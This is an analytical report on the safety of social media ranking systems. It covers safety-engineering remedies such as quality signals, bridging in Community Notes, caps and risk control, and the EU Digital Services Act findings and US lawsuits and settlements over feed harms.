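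Even access to public data has been contentious. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. That December, it fined X for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

Getting useful non-public data depends largely on knowing what to request. Bekavac and Mayer note that the DSA neither mentions nor excludes source code, and researchers can base their requests on the 13 gaps the pair list. For instance, to learn whether a paid badge increases reach, a researcher could ask X to score matching posts with the badge switched on and off.

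A researcher could also ask the company for the results of its A/B tests and holdouts. These would get around the sample-size problem, because the company has already assigned millions of users to different rankings. But the company can only supply results from tests it chose to run, and its records contain no diagnoses. Linking those records to medical records would normally require each user's consent. Researchers will not get consent from 32 million people, but they could more realistically seek it from a few hundred already at high risk, such as those with a history of eating disorders.

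## Ways of making ranking safer

In the paper that excludes recommenders from safety, Varshney and Alemzadeh list four ways engineers reduce danger. They apply these to surgical robots, self-driving cars and loan decisions, but each has a rough equivalent in ranking.

| Strategy | Example from engineering | Closest equivalent in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keeping hydrogen out of an airship | Scoring posts by something other than engagement |
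| Safety reserves | Building a structure to bear more than its expected load | Limiting repetition or the share of unwanted items |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Emergency downranking, or switching to a simpler feed |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and posted warnings | Staged release, red teams and user controls |

### Scoring posts by more than engagement

Changing the objective of a ranking system removes a reason to promote harmful posts but leaves the posts in the system. It is therefore a weaker measure than inherently safe design in engineering, which removes the hazard itself, such as the hydrogen in an airship. Facebook came closest to removing a hazard in 2021, when it stopped using expected comments and shares to rank political posts higher in the feed.

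Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of signal that companies use alongside engagement to rank posts. A quality score is the same for every viewer. Paid raters or a trained classifier might score a post for clickbait, nudity or spam. An item-level survey asks a random sample of users about a particular post, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Too few people answer for the company to rank posts directly from the responses, so it trains a model to predict everyone else's answers and includes the predictions in the ranking formula.

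These predictions correlate only weakly with users' actual answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2, which means the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Using them in ranking can still change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The long tests at Facebook and YouTube suggest that quality signals reduce activity at first and increase it later. The evidence on surveys is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with whether users kept coming back, but the workshop's participants knew of no clear public evidence of this. Neither kind of signal has measurably improved people's lives. After Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions", the company surveyed 100,000 people and found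 no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users who had gone without it for six months.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and on a five-point scale they rate almost everything a four or a five.

### Penalising harm when tastes change

A company could also subtract a penalty for harm from the score. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove that such a penalty may have no effect. In their model, the recommender never suggests harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find one elsewhere. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, *h* is the chance that someone who looks elsewhere picks a harmful item, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty,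 the system maximises:

*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)*h*

If the user's tastes never change, *h* is constant, so increasing *p* improves the result however large *λ* is. The best policy is then to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click on. This is also the best policy without the penalty, so a company could add the penalty in good faith and not change the feed at all.

The penalty starts to matter if tastes move towards whatever the user has just chosen. A user may be most likely to click on a brutal but permitted film today, and choosing it may make them more likely to look for something worse next month. Chee and colleagues prove that one obvious method can be arbitrarily far from the best policy. It finds the best recommendations for the user's present tastes, works out how those recommendations will change the tastes, and repeats. Each round treats tastes as fixed, so it ignores the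 penalty again. Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the user's long-run tastes, then adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

A test of the new method used film ratings, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if IMDb rated its violence, drug use or other content "severe". For action films, the long-run chance of a harmful choice was 5.5% with the new method, compared with 7.1% for a system that assumed fixed tastes, and the chance of a click was 81.0%, compared with 77.8%. For fantasy films, the new method did no better than the method of repeated rounds.

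The ratings came from real people, but the researchers simulated all the reactions with their own model of how tastes change. They also assumed that the recommender could identify every harmful item. A real platform would recommend some harmful items.

### Favouring what opposing groups both approve of

Bridging means ranking items higher if people who usually disagree approve of them. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) covers several versions, including one that looks for items whose ratings don't split into two opposing camps. The best-documented example is Community Notes on X, in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree support it.

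Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula at the core of the system. Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and the model predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generously the user rates, and *i*<sub>n</sub> is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The system estimates these values from the ratings and publishes the note if *i*<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40.

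Suppose that *μ* is 0.3, that all users are equally generous, and that they belong to two camps with *f*<sub>u</sub> values of 1 and −1. On note A, 90 people from the first camp vote "helpful" and 10 from the second vote "not helpful". The average rating is 0.90, but the fitted values are *f*<sub>n</sub> = 0.5 and *i*<sub>n</sub> = 0.2, so X would not publish the note. On note B, three-quarters of each camp vote "helpful". The average is lower, at 0.75, but both camps rate the note the same, so *f*<sub>n</sub> is 0 and *i*<sub>n</sub> is 0.45, and X would publish it.

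The real estimates differ somewhat because the model also penalises large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), it penalises *i*<sub>n</sub> five times as heavily as *f*<sub>n</sub>. The model therefore tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint where possible.

In the original test, *Birdwatch* (2022), users with different political affiliations found notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen without it. Bridging may also work for other content. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those popular with one side.

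Requiring agreement also leaves out many notes. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% had reached "helpful" status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. A correct note fails if one camp rejects it, which is most likely on the most divisive subjects. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that X's model has only one scale of viewpoints. If that scale runs from left to right, a note could pass with support from both ends even if it divides people by religion or nationality.

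Outsiders can also fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues describe an attack in which a group's accounts first rate old notes so that the system places the accounts at different points on the scale. The accounts then all vote for the same new note, and the system counts this as agreement between opponents. In a simulation with X's data, fewer than ten such votes would have been enough to publish up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores. The simulation covered only the core formula, without X's other defences against coordinated voting. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since added protections against this attack.

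Applying bridging to a whole feed is harder because most posts get too few ratings from each side, so the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues used software to predict which posts would bridge. One feed replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Another promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and a third also downranked insults and outrage.

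Of these three feeds, only the one that also downranked hostile posts significantly reduced affective polarisation, by 0.042 standard deviations. Adding posts from reliable news outlets had a similar effect (0.044). All five feeds in the trial had an estimated effect in the direction of less polarisation, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

Engagement changed only slightly, and the effect varied by platform. Averaged over the five feeds, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed need not conflict with the business model, but their evidence covers only desktop use. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the feed that added news and one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes.

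Bridging does little about harms unrelated to group conflict. For example, conservatives and liberals may both like a dieting video that could harm someone with anorexia.

### Limits on repetition and on unwanted items

Limiting repeated recommendations can protect users who are harmed by seeing similar content repeatedly, without changing the ranking objective for everyone. In 2023, YouTube announced limits for American teenagers on repeated recommendations of videos that idealise particular body weights or fitness levels. The reasoning is that one such video may be harmless, but dozens in a row are not.

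How well a cap works depends on how well the system recognises the topic. In the test by Jamie and colleagues, TikTok accounts that lingered on mental health videos received about 18 of them among 40 videos a day. If a platform capped the topic at four a day but recognised only half of these videos, it would miss nine and allow four, so about 13 would get through. If it recognised one in 20, it would usually recognise only one of the 18, and the cap would have no effect. A cap also applies to videos about recovery unless the system can distinguish them from other mental health videos.

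A more formal kind of reserve sets a maximum for the rate of unwanted recommendations. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, do this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that works with any existing recommender. The system gives each item a score and removes those below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator takes records from *n* past users and calculates, for each possible threshold, the average share of their recommendations that they would have flagged as unwanted. It then uses the lowest threshold for which:

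(*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)) × average unwanted share + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The expected share of unwanted items for a new user is then at most *α*. The second term is a safety margin for having seen only *n* past users. If the target is 1%, the average share in the records must be no higher than 0.9% with 999 past users, and must be zero with 99.

This guarantee has two main conditions. The first is that new users must resemble past ones, as if all of them had been drawn in random order from the same population. A feed that changes its users' tastes, or a sudden crisis, can violate this condition. The second is that raising the threshold must never increase the share of unwanted items. This can fail because removing a harmless item from a list of ten with one unwanted item raises the share from 10% to 11%. The operator can fix this by assigning each threshold the largest share found at that threshold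 or any higher one.

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from 5,657 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video service. The share of unwanted videos stayed at or below the target, but the recommendations became less relevant. Removing videos also shortened the list, and eliminating all unwanted videos meant removing everything. The researchers filled the gaps with videos the user had already watched and not flagged. This preserved more of the ranking's quality but gave users fewer new videos.

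The replacement method initially broke the guarantee because some users flagged a video only the second time they saw it, and many of them had skipped it the first time. When the researchers reused only videos that the person had watched for a while, the share of unwanted videos returned to the target.

The guarantee covers an average over users, so, as with prevalence, a few people could still get almost only unwanted items. It also counts only what people flag, so someone who watches self-harm videos for hours without flagging any would appear to be at no risk. Among Kuaishou users who flagged anything during the month studied, 60% flagged at most one video in 1,000.

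Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a different reserve for unequal risks, a rule that one group's risk of harm may be at most 5/4 of everyone else's. For eating disorders, this rule would forbid the 44-fold difference that Griffiths and colleagues found in TikTok videos promoting the illness. But the platform would have to know who is ill, which means collecting or inferring sensitive medical information. Cunningham and colleagues cite a modified version of YouTube's recommender that avoids this problem. It aims to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users with the most exposure to it, whom the company can identify from viewing records alone.

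### Failing safely

During a failure in 2021, Facebook's ranking system did not downrank posts that it should have held back. A safe-fail design would automatically refuse to recommend any post that had not passed its checks. However, a fault in the checks would also hold back harmless posts, including urgent ones such as flood warnings.

In other uses of machine learning, a model that is uncertain can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Google does only the first of these when it withholds an AI Overview. A person could not take over the ranking of a feed in the fraction of a second before the page loads. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that only an automatic stop is practical at such speeds.

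Emergency measures do not work automatically. Facebook's "break-glass" measures around the 2020 US election needed staff to recognise a crisis, choose the settings and later decide when it was over. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that views of untrustworthy news fell while the measures were in place, but there was no randomised comparison group to show whether the measures caused the fall. Facebook relaxed some of the measures after the vote and brought some back when a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

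Emergency ranking measures risk starting too late or stopping too early. In early 2015, Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts, so it could hardly have recognised a crisis in Myanmar in time. Downranking posts during an emergency can also hide accurate reporting about it.

The simplest fallback is a chronological feed, which needs no predictions. It loses the company money because people use the platform less. In the 2020 experiments, it reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. On Twitter, a long-term holdout group with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

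A chronological feed is not reliably safer than a ranked one. It increased the share of untrustworthy content by about 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts on Twitter by about 8%. The ranked feeds in these comparisons included quality filters as well as engagement predictions, so turning off ranking also removed much of the protection. A better fallback would keep the filters and drop only the engagement predictions. Neither fallback undoes what a ranked feed has already changed, such as the accounts a person follows.

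### Staged release, red teams and user controls

In a staged release, a company gives a new ranking to perhaps 1% of users, checks the results and then extends it. This works well for detecting obvious faults, such as a surge in violent videos. It is much worse at detecting rare harms, because even a million people are too few to reveal a modest rise in an event that affects 1 user in 10,000. A small first stage also gives creators little reason to change what they make, so it can't show how they will respond to a full launch.

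A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before others do. Selvam and colleagues' work on Community Notes is an example, since X's own staff helped design the attack. For a feed, a red team might run accounts that behave like distressed teenagers and record what the system recommends. These tests can miss failures that the team didn't think to look for.

User controls include buttons such as "not interested", lists of muted words and the choice of a chronological feed. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users use any control other than the one for following accounts. Research at Twitter found that between 1% and 10% of users opt out of the ranked feed. The controls also don't always work. In a study of Kuaishou by De Toni and colleagues, about 8% of users were shown a video again after reporting it.

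Defaults make a large difference to how many people use a setting. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two defaults for a setting that hides the number of likes on a post. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, compared with 35% who left it on when it was on by default.

An opt-out from risky ranking protects few people. If a control halves a user's risk and 2% of users turn it on, total harm falls by 1%, assuming those users face the same risk as everyone else. It would fall by more if the people most at risk were the most likely to use the control. But someone with an eating disorder may not want to stop watching dieting videos, and a 14-year-old may not know that the setting exists. An opt-out also does nothing for people harmed by other users' feeds. A refugee who leaves Facebook can still be attacked by a neighbour who reads calls for violence there.

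User controls can also protect people who don't use them, if the platform uses the choices of those who do to rank posts for everyone. In a test that Facebook described in 2022, its ranking system predicted which posts users would dismiss, based on the clicks of the minority who had dismissed posts before. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%, and survey measures such as "worth your time" improved by 3–4%. However, groups can dismiss or report posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much these signals count or give less weight to users who misuse them.

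Language models could make controls easier to use. Instead of searching through settings, a person could write, "Show me less about dieting, but keep the recipes." In the trial by Stray and colleagues, outside software used language models to re-rank posts while people used a feed, although it applied the researchers' criteria rather than each user's wishes. Participants in the industry workshop doubted that many people would write whole sentences when so few press a button. A model would also have to follow a request for more dieting videos, unless someone had decided that it should not.

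### Who chooses the values

The main objection to all these remedies is that someone must decide what counts as quality, harm or a worthwhile post, and at present that is mostly the company. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which designers have an idea, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users and then run an A/B test. Users take part mainly by reacting to a finished design, and the designers choose which reactions to measure.

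A company that keeps engagement as the objective is still deciding that a reply or a minute of viewing is what matters. Asking users only partly avoids this problem, because the company chooses the questions. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change.

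Bridging is arguably more neutral. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that the Community Notes algorithm learns the opposing viewpoints from votes instead of using preset labels such as "liberal" and "conservative", and that anyone can reproduce its decisions from public code and data. But X chose the single scale and the threshold of 0.40. Treating agreement as a sign of merit is also a value judgment, and it can work against a minority whose complaint is true but unpopular.

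A second approach is to let users choose among rankers made by different organisations. The platform would supply the posts and the chosen ranker would order them, as third-party feeds already do on Bluesky. A parent could choose a ranker run by a children's charity, and someone who follows the news could choose one run by a newspaper. This limits the power of any single company, but each ranker needs funding and access to what its users see. These rankers may also attract few users. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the browser extension, but only 5,294 still had it in January. Participants could not choose their feed, though, so people who pick their own ranker might keep it longer.

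Letting people choose their own ranker also lets them pick one that feeds their hatred or their illness. Choice works well for disagreements about taste, where a bad choice mainly affects the person who makes it, but poorly for incitement, because the victims have no say in what the perpetrators read. Someone would have to write minimum rules that apply to every ranker.

Ekstrand and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should help design it and judge whether it works. Their model is participatory design, which began in Scandinavian trade unions that wanted workers to have a say over new technology. For a recommender, the participants would include users, creators and others it affects. For instance, a panel could hear evidence on self-harm content and decide how much of it a feed may show a teenager.

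Involving the people affected has worked in workplaces, where they are easy to identify and can meet. A service with a billion users in countries with different laws and religions has no such group, and whoever selects a panel to represent them influences the result. Panels would probably work best on narrow questions in a single country. They would also need some power over the company, which could otherwise ignore any recommendation that reduced its revenue.

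## Who answers for harm spread over millions of people

Someone who sues over an injury normally has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused it. Much of the evidence on ranking systems can't prove this, because it shows that a harm became more common in a population but not which people would have avoided it without the system.

The European Union has responded mainly by regulating the risk itself, so nobody has to identify a victim. In the United States, injured users and state governments have sued the companies instead.

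### A higher rate and a single plaintiff

Suppose that the rare outcome in the earlier invented example, which a new ranking raised from 100 to 110 cases per million users, is an illness. On a service with a billion users, 110,000 people fall ill, and 10,000 of them would have stayed well under the old ranking. If nothing distinguishes these people from the rest, the chance that the ranking caused a particular person's illness is:

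(new rate − old rate) ÷ new rate = (110 − 100) ÷ 110 ≈ 9%

On this evidence, all 110,000 people would lose in court, and the company would pay nothing for the 10,000 illnesses its ranking caused. If the ranking had tripled the rate to 300, the chance that it caused any one person's illness would be 67%. All 300,000 people who fell ill could then win, including the 100,000 who would have been ill anyway. The threshold is a doubling of the rate, which some US courts have used as a benchmark in cases about toxic chemicals.

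The formula counts only extra cases, so it underestimates how many people the ranking harms if the ranking also makes existing illnesses worse. Evidence about the individual, such as the coroner had in Molly Russell's case, can also change the odds. In California, a jury decides whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so the conduct need not be the only cause.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

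Four articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA) deal most directly with ranking. Article 27 requires online platforms other than small firms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in their recommender systems and why, and how users can change them. It does not require platforms to publish their weights.

Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. Under Article 38, they must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling (predicting a person's interests from their data), such as a chronological feed. An official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026).

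Article 34 requires each company to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression and privacy
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence

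The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommender systems influence that risk. Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, which can include testing and adapting its recommender systems. The company chooses the measures, but the European Commission can judge them inadequate.

A company can complete such an assessment without measuring the risk in question. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's report for 2025, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing similar videos may harm well-being even if each video is allowed. But TikTok rates this risk together with others, such as dangerous challenges, and gives the whole category one score, "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. Its evidence for the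 lower score included removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm. Isola points out that these removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings. The company may then inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The case can end with binding commitments from the company, or with a decision that the company broke the law and a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A fine on Meta could exceed €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

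### The Commission's findings in 2026

In 2026, the European Commission issued several preliminary findings about design and ranking. The first, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), was that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The Commission made similar allegations against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), objecting that users can easily dismiss Meta's time limits and that parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill. Two weeks later, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) dealt with who can see minors' videos.

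| Date | Service | Allegation | Changes the Commission suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
| 24 July | TikTok | Unsafe accounts for minors | Limit who sees minors' videos by default, stop recommending them to other users |
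| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time |
| 3 December | Facebook and Instagram | Inadequate action on scam advertisements | Verify advertisers, make reporting easier |

In April, the Commission had also made preliminary findings about how Meta keeps children under 13 off its services. The December case is an example of diffuse harm. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments.

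### TikTok's For You feed

In its November findings, the Commission challenges engagement ranking itself. It alleges that when someone watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok treats this as interest and recommends more, which may worsen anxiety, body dissatisfaction or an existing eating disorder. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* describes two failures the Commission sees in TikTok's safeguards: measures to vary the feed do not reduce similar videos enough, and the "not interested" button may not change the feed because viewing time counts for more than the user's stated choice.

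Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the allegation concerns repetition, not individual videos. An official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

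The Commission's proposal to stop using viewing time would remove a signal that strongly affected the test accounts of Jamie and colleagues. TikTok would also lose its main information about people who rarely press a button. The feed might then show them whatever is popular, or rely more on likes, which a person with an eating disorder may also give to dieting videos.

TikTok rejects the findings. A spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how the platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company says it gives users direct control over what they see.

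None of the findings in the table is final. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision on TikTok's For You feed. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the DSA but fined only three companies: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). It fined X about 17 months after issuing the preliminary findings. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's feed would come around April 2028, and TikTok could then appeal to the EU's courts.

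Julian Morgan doubts that courts would uphold such decisions on appeal. In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), about the July case against Meta, he argues that a company must be able to foresee what the law requires before an authority punishes it. The DSA mentions neither infinite scroll nor autoplay, and the Commission has not used its power to publish guidelines on reducing these risks. He therefore sees the findings as an opening offer in a negotiation.

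His objection is weaker for recommender systems than for autoplay, because Articles 34 and 35 name recommender systems. But neither article specifies how many similar videos in a row are too many. A separate case against Meta shows that negotiation can work. On 30 November, the Commission announced that Meta would let people report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, in exchange for an end to that case.

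New legislation could make the duties more precise. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Because the rule says "solely", a platform could comply by adding one minor signal of another kind.

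### Australia's proposed opt-out

Australia plans to require social media companies to let users opt out of the algorithm and see a feed of updates from friends, family and pages they follow. The proposal would also make the companies responsible for protecting under-18s from material such as pornography and content that encourages eating disorders. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* quotes Lisa Harrison, a lecturer at Flinders University, who doubts that many people will use the option. She cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which about 20% wanted to turn off personalised recommendations.

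TikTok's 0.2% suggests that far fewer would actually do so, although the survey covered other people and services, and some TikTok users may not know the option exists. The proposed duty towards under-18s could reach more of the people at risk because it does not depend on teenagers changing a setting.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Both companies rejected the verdict, and Google announced an appeal. The case was a test for thousands of similar claims. The jury had to decide whether the services had harmed this woman and did not have to determine how often they harm teenagers.

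The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its services were for children, including the danger of sexual exploitation. Because the state was the plaintiff, it did not have to prove that a particular child had become ill. Meta said it would appeal.

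A much larger group of states sued Meta in 2023. They claimed, among other things, that its algorithms deliberately push users into "rabbit holes", according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023). The trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026 and ended in its second week, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied the allegations.

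Meta put the total at about $18 billion. Of this, $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and payments (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*). The remaining $12.7 billion averages $1.27 billion a year over ten years. NPR reports that Meta's latest quarterly profit was about $16 billion. At that rate, the guaranteed payments would take about 2% of Meta's annual profit.

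The product changes may matter more than the money. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta will hide like counts on minors' posts, offer minors a non-personalised feed, and give an independent auditor broad access to information. According to the privacy group EPIC, parents can make the non-personalised feed the default, and the audits will last five years.

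Another term of the settlement bars Meta from misleading the public about its safety features. At the trial, the states questioned the head of Instagram about publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close the app. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

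In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy objects that the settlement leaves Meta's business model alone. The group argues that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and does so by selling young people's attention. A time limit reduces the amount of content teenagers see but need not change the kind. A girl with an eating disorder could still spend her two hours on dieting videos, unless she or a parent chooses the other feed.

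In September 2026, TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). EU officials told journalists that the settlement does not go as deep into the recommendation system as their case. Neither this settlement nor Meta's settlement with the states ends the private lawsuits, and thousands of cases over harm to minors were still pending against social media companies when Meta settled.

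### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person libelled in a letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if a user posts the same letter on Facebook, the victim can usually sue only the user.

Plaintiffs therefore try to base their claims on the company's design rather than users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after a fatal high-speed car crash, blaming a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because Snap had made the filter itself and could have changed it without monitoring anyone's messages.

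Infinite scroll fits this argument fairly well, since it can keep a teenager awake with cookery videos as easily as with dieting videos. Ranking fits it less well, because a stream of self-harm videos is dangerous for what the videos contain, and other users made them. In 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the federal cases, let injured users pursue claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred their claims about algorithms that promote addictive use.

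Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects ranking. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's For You page showed her a "blackout challenge" video. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman. Another appeals court ruled for Meta, holding that arranging posts is part of publishing them and that she had not adequately linked Facebook to the murder.

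States can partly avoid the dispute by accusing a company of deception, because the company wrote its own safety statements. In August 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal based on Section 230 and refused to stop the states' trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026). The settlement then ended the trial before there was a verdict for higher courts to review.

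Companies also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech against government interference, including court judgments. They argue that choosing and ordering posts is editorial work, like laying out a newspaper. The US Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but only for feeds that apply the platform's own standards about content. It left open whether this protection covers an algorithm that responds solely to users' behaviour.

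Plaintiffs can argue that a platform expresses no opinion when it uses an engagement formula to show people whatever holds their attention. But real feeds combine engagement predictions with content rules. X predicts how users will react to posts and also filters out posts that Grok has labelled as gore or spam. A court would have to decide whether X's ranking as a whole counts as editorial judgment or assess the parts separately.

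The two defences are in tension. If ranking is the company's own speech, as the court held in *Anderson*, the company can no longer say it is only publishing what others wrote. Companies reply that every publisher of other people's words makes editorial choices, and that Congress meant to protect those choices.

### Which harms each route can reach

Lawsuits work best for people with a severe injury and detailed records of what they saw, but even good records may not show whether the system caused the injury. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, killed himself in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users. The company had withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This finding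 does not establish that the changes would have saved his life.

People who each lose a few minutes of sleep have too little at stake to sue alone. A class action combines many small claims, but its members must have enough in common, and a company can argue that every feed was different. Lawsuits help even less when the harm comes through other users. A family that catches measles because vaccination fell in their town can't show which neighbours a feed dissuaded from vaccinating.

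State lawsuits can cover harm to a whole population because the penalty does not depend on proving each injury. However, claims of deception depend on showing that what a company said differed from what it knew. This gives companies a reason not to study their effects on teenagers, since they would then have fewer documents to disclose at trial. The DSA gives them the opposite incentive, because failing to assess a serious risk is itself a breach.

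The DSA also covers damage to elections and public debate, for which there may be no individual plaintiff. Yet the ranking cases in the table above all concern users' well-being or the safety of minors. A case about political harm would be harder to prove because experiments on opinion have had mixed results. It would also be risky, since a regulator that orders a platform to rank lawful political posts differently influences what citizens read about their government.

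Fines under the DSA do not go to the people harmed. Article 54 gives users a right to seek compensation for damage from a breach of the law, but each user would have to prove that the breach caused the damage.
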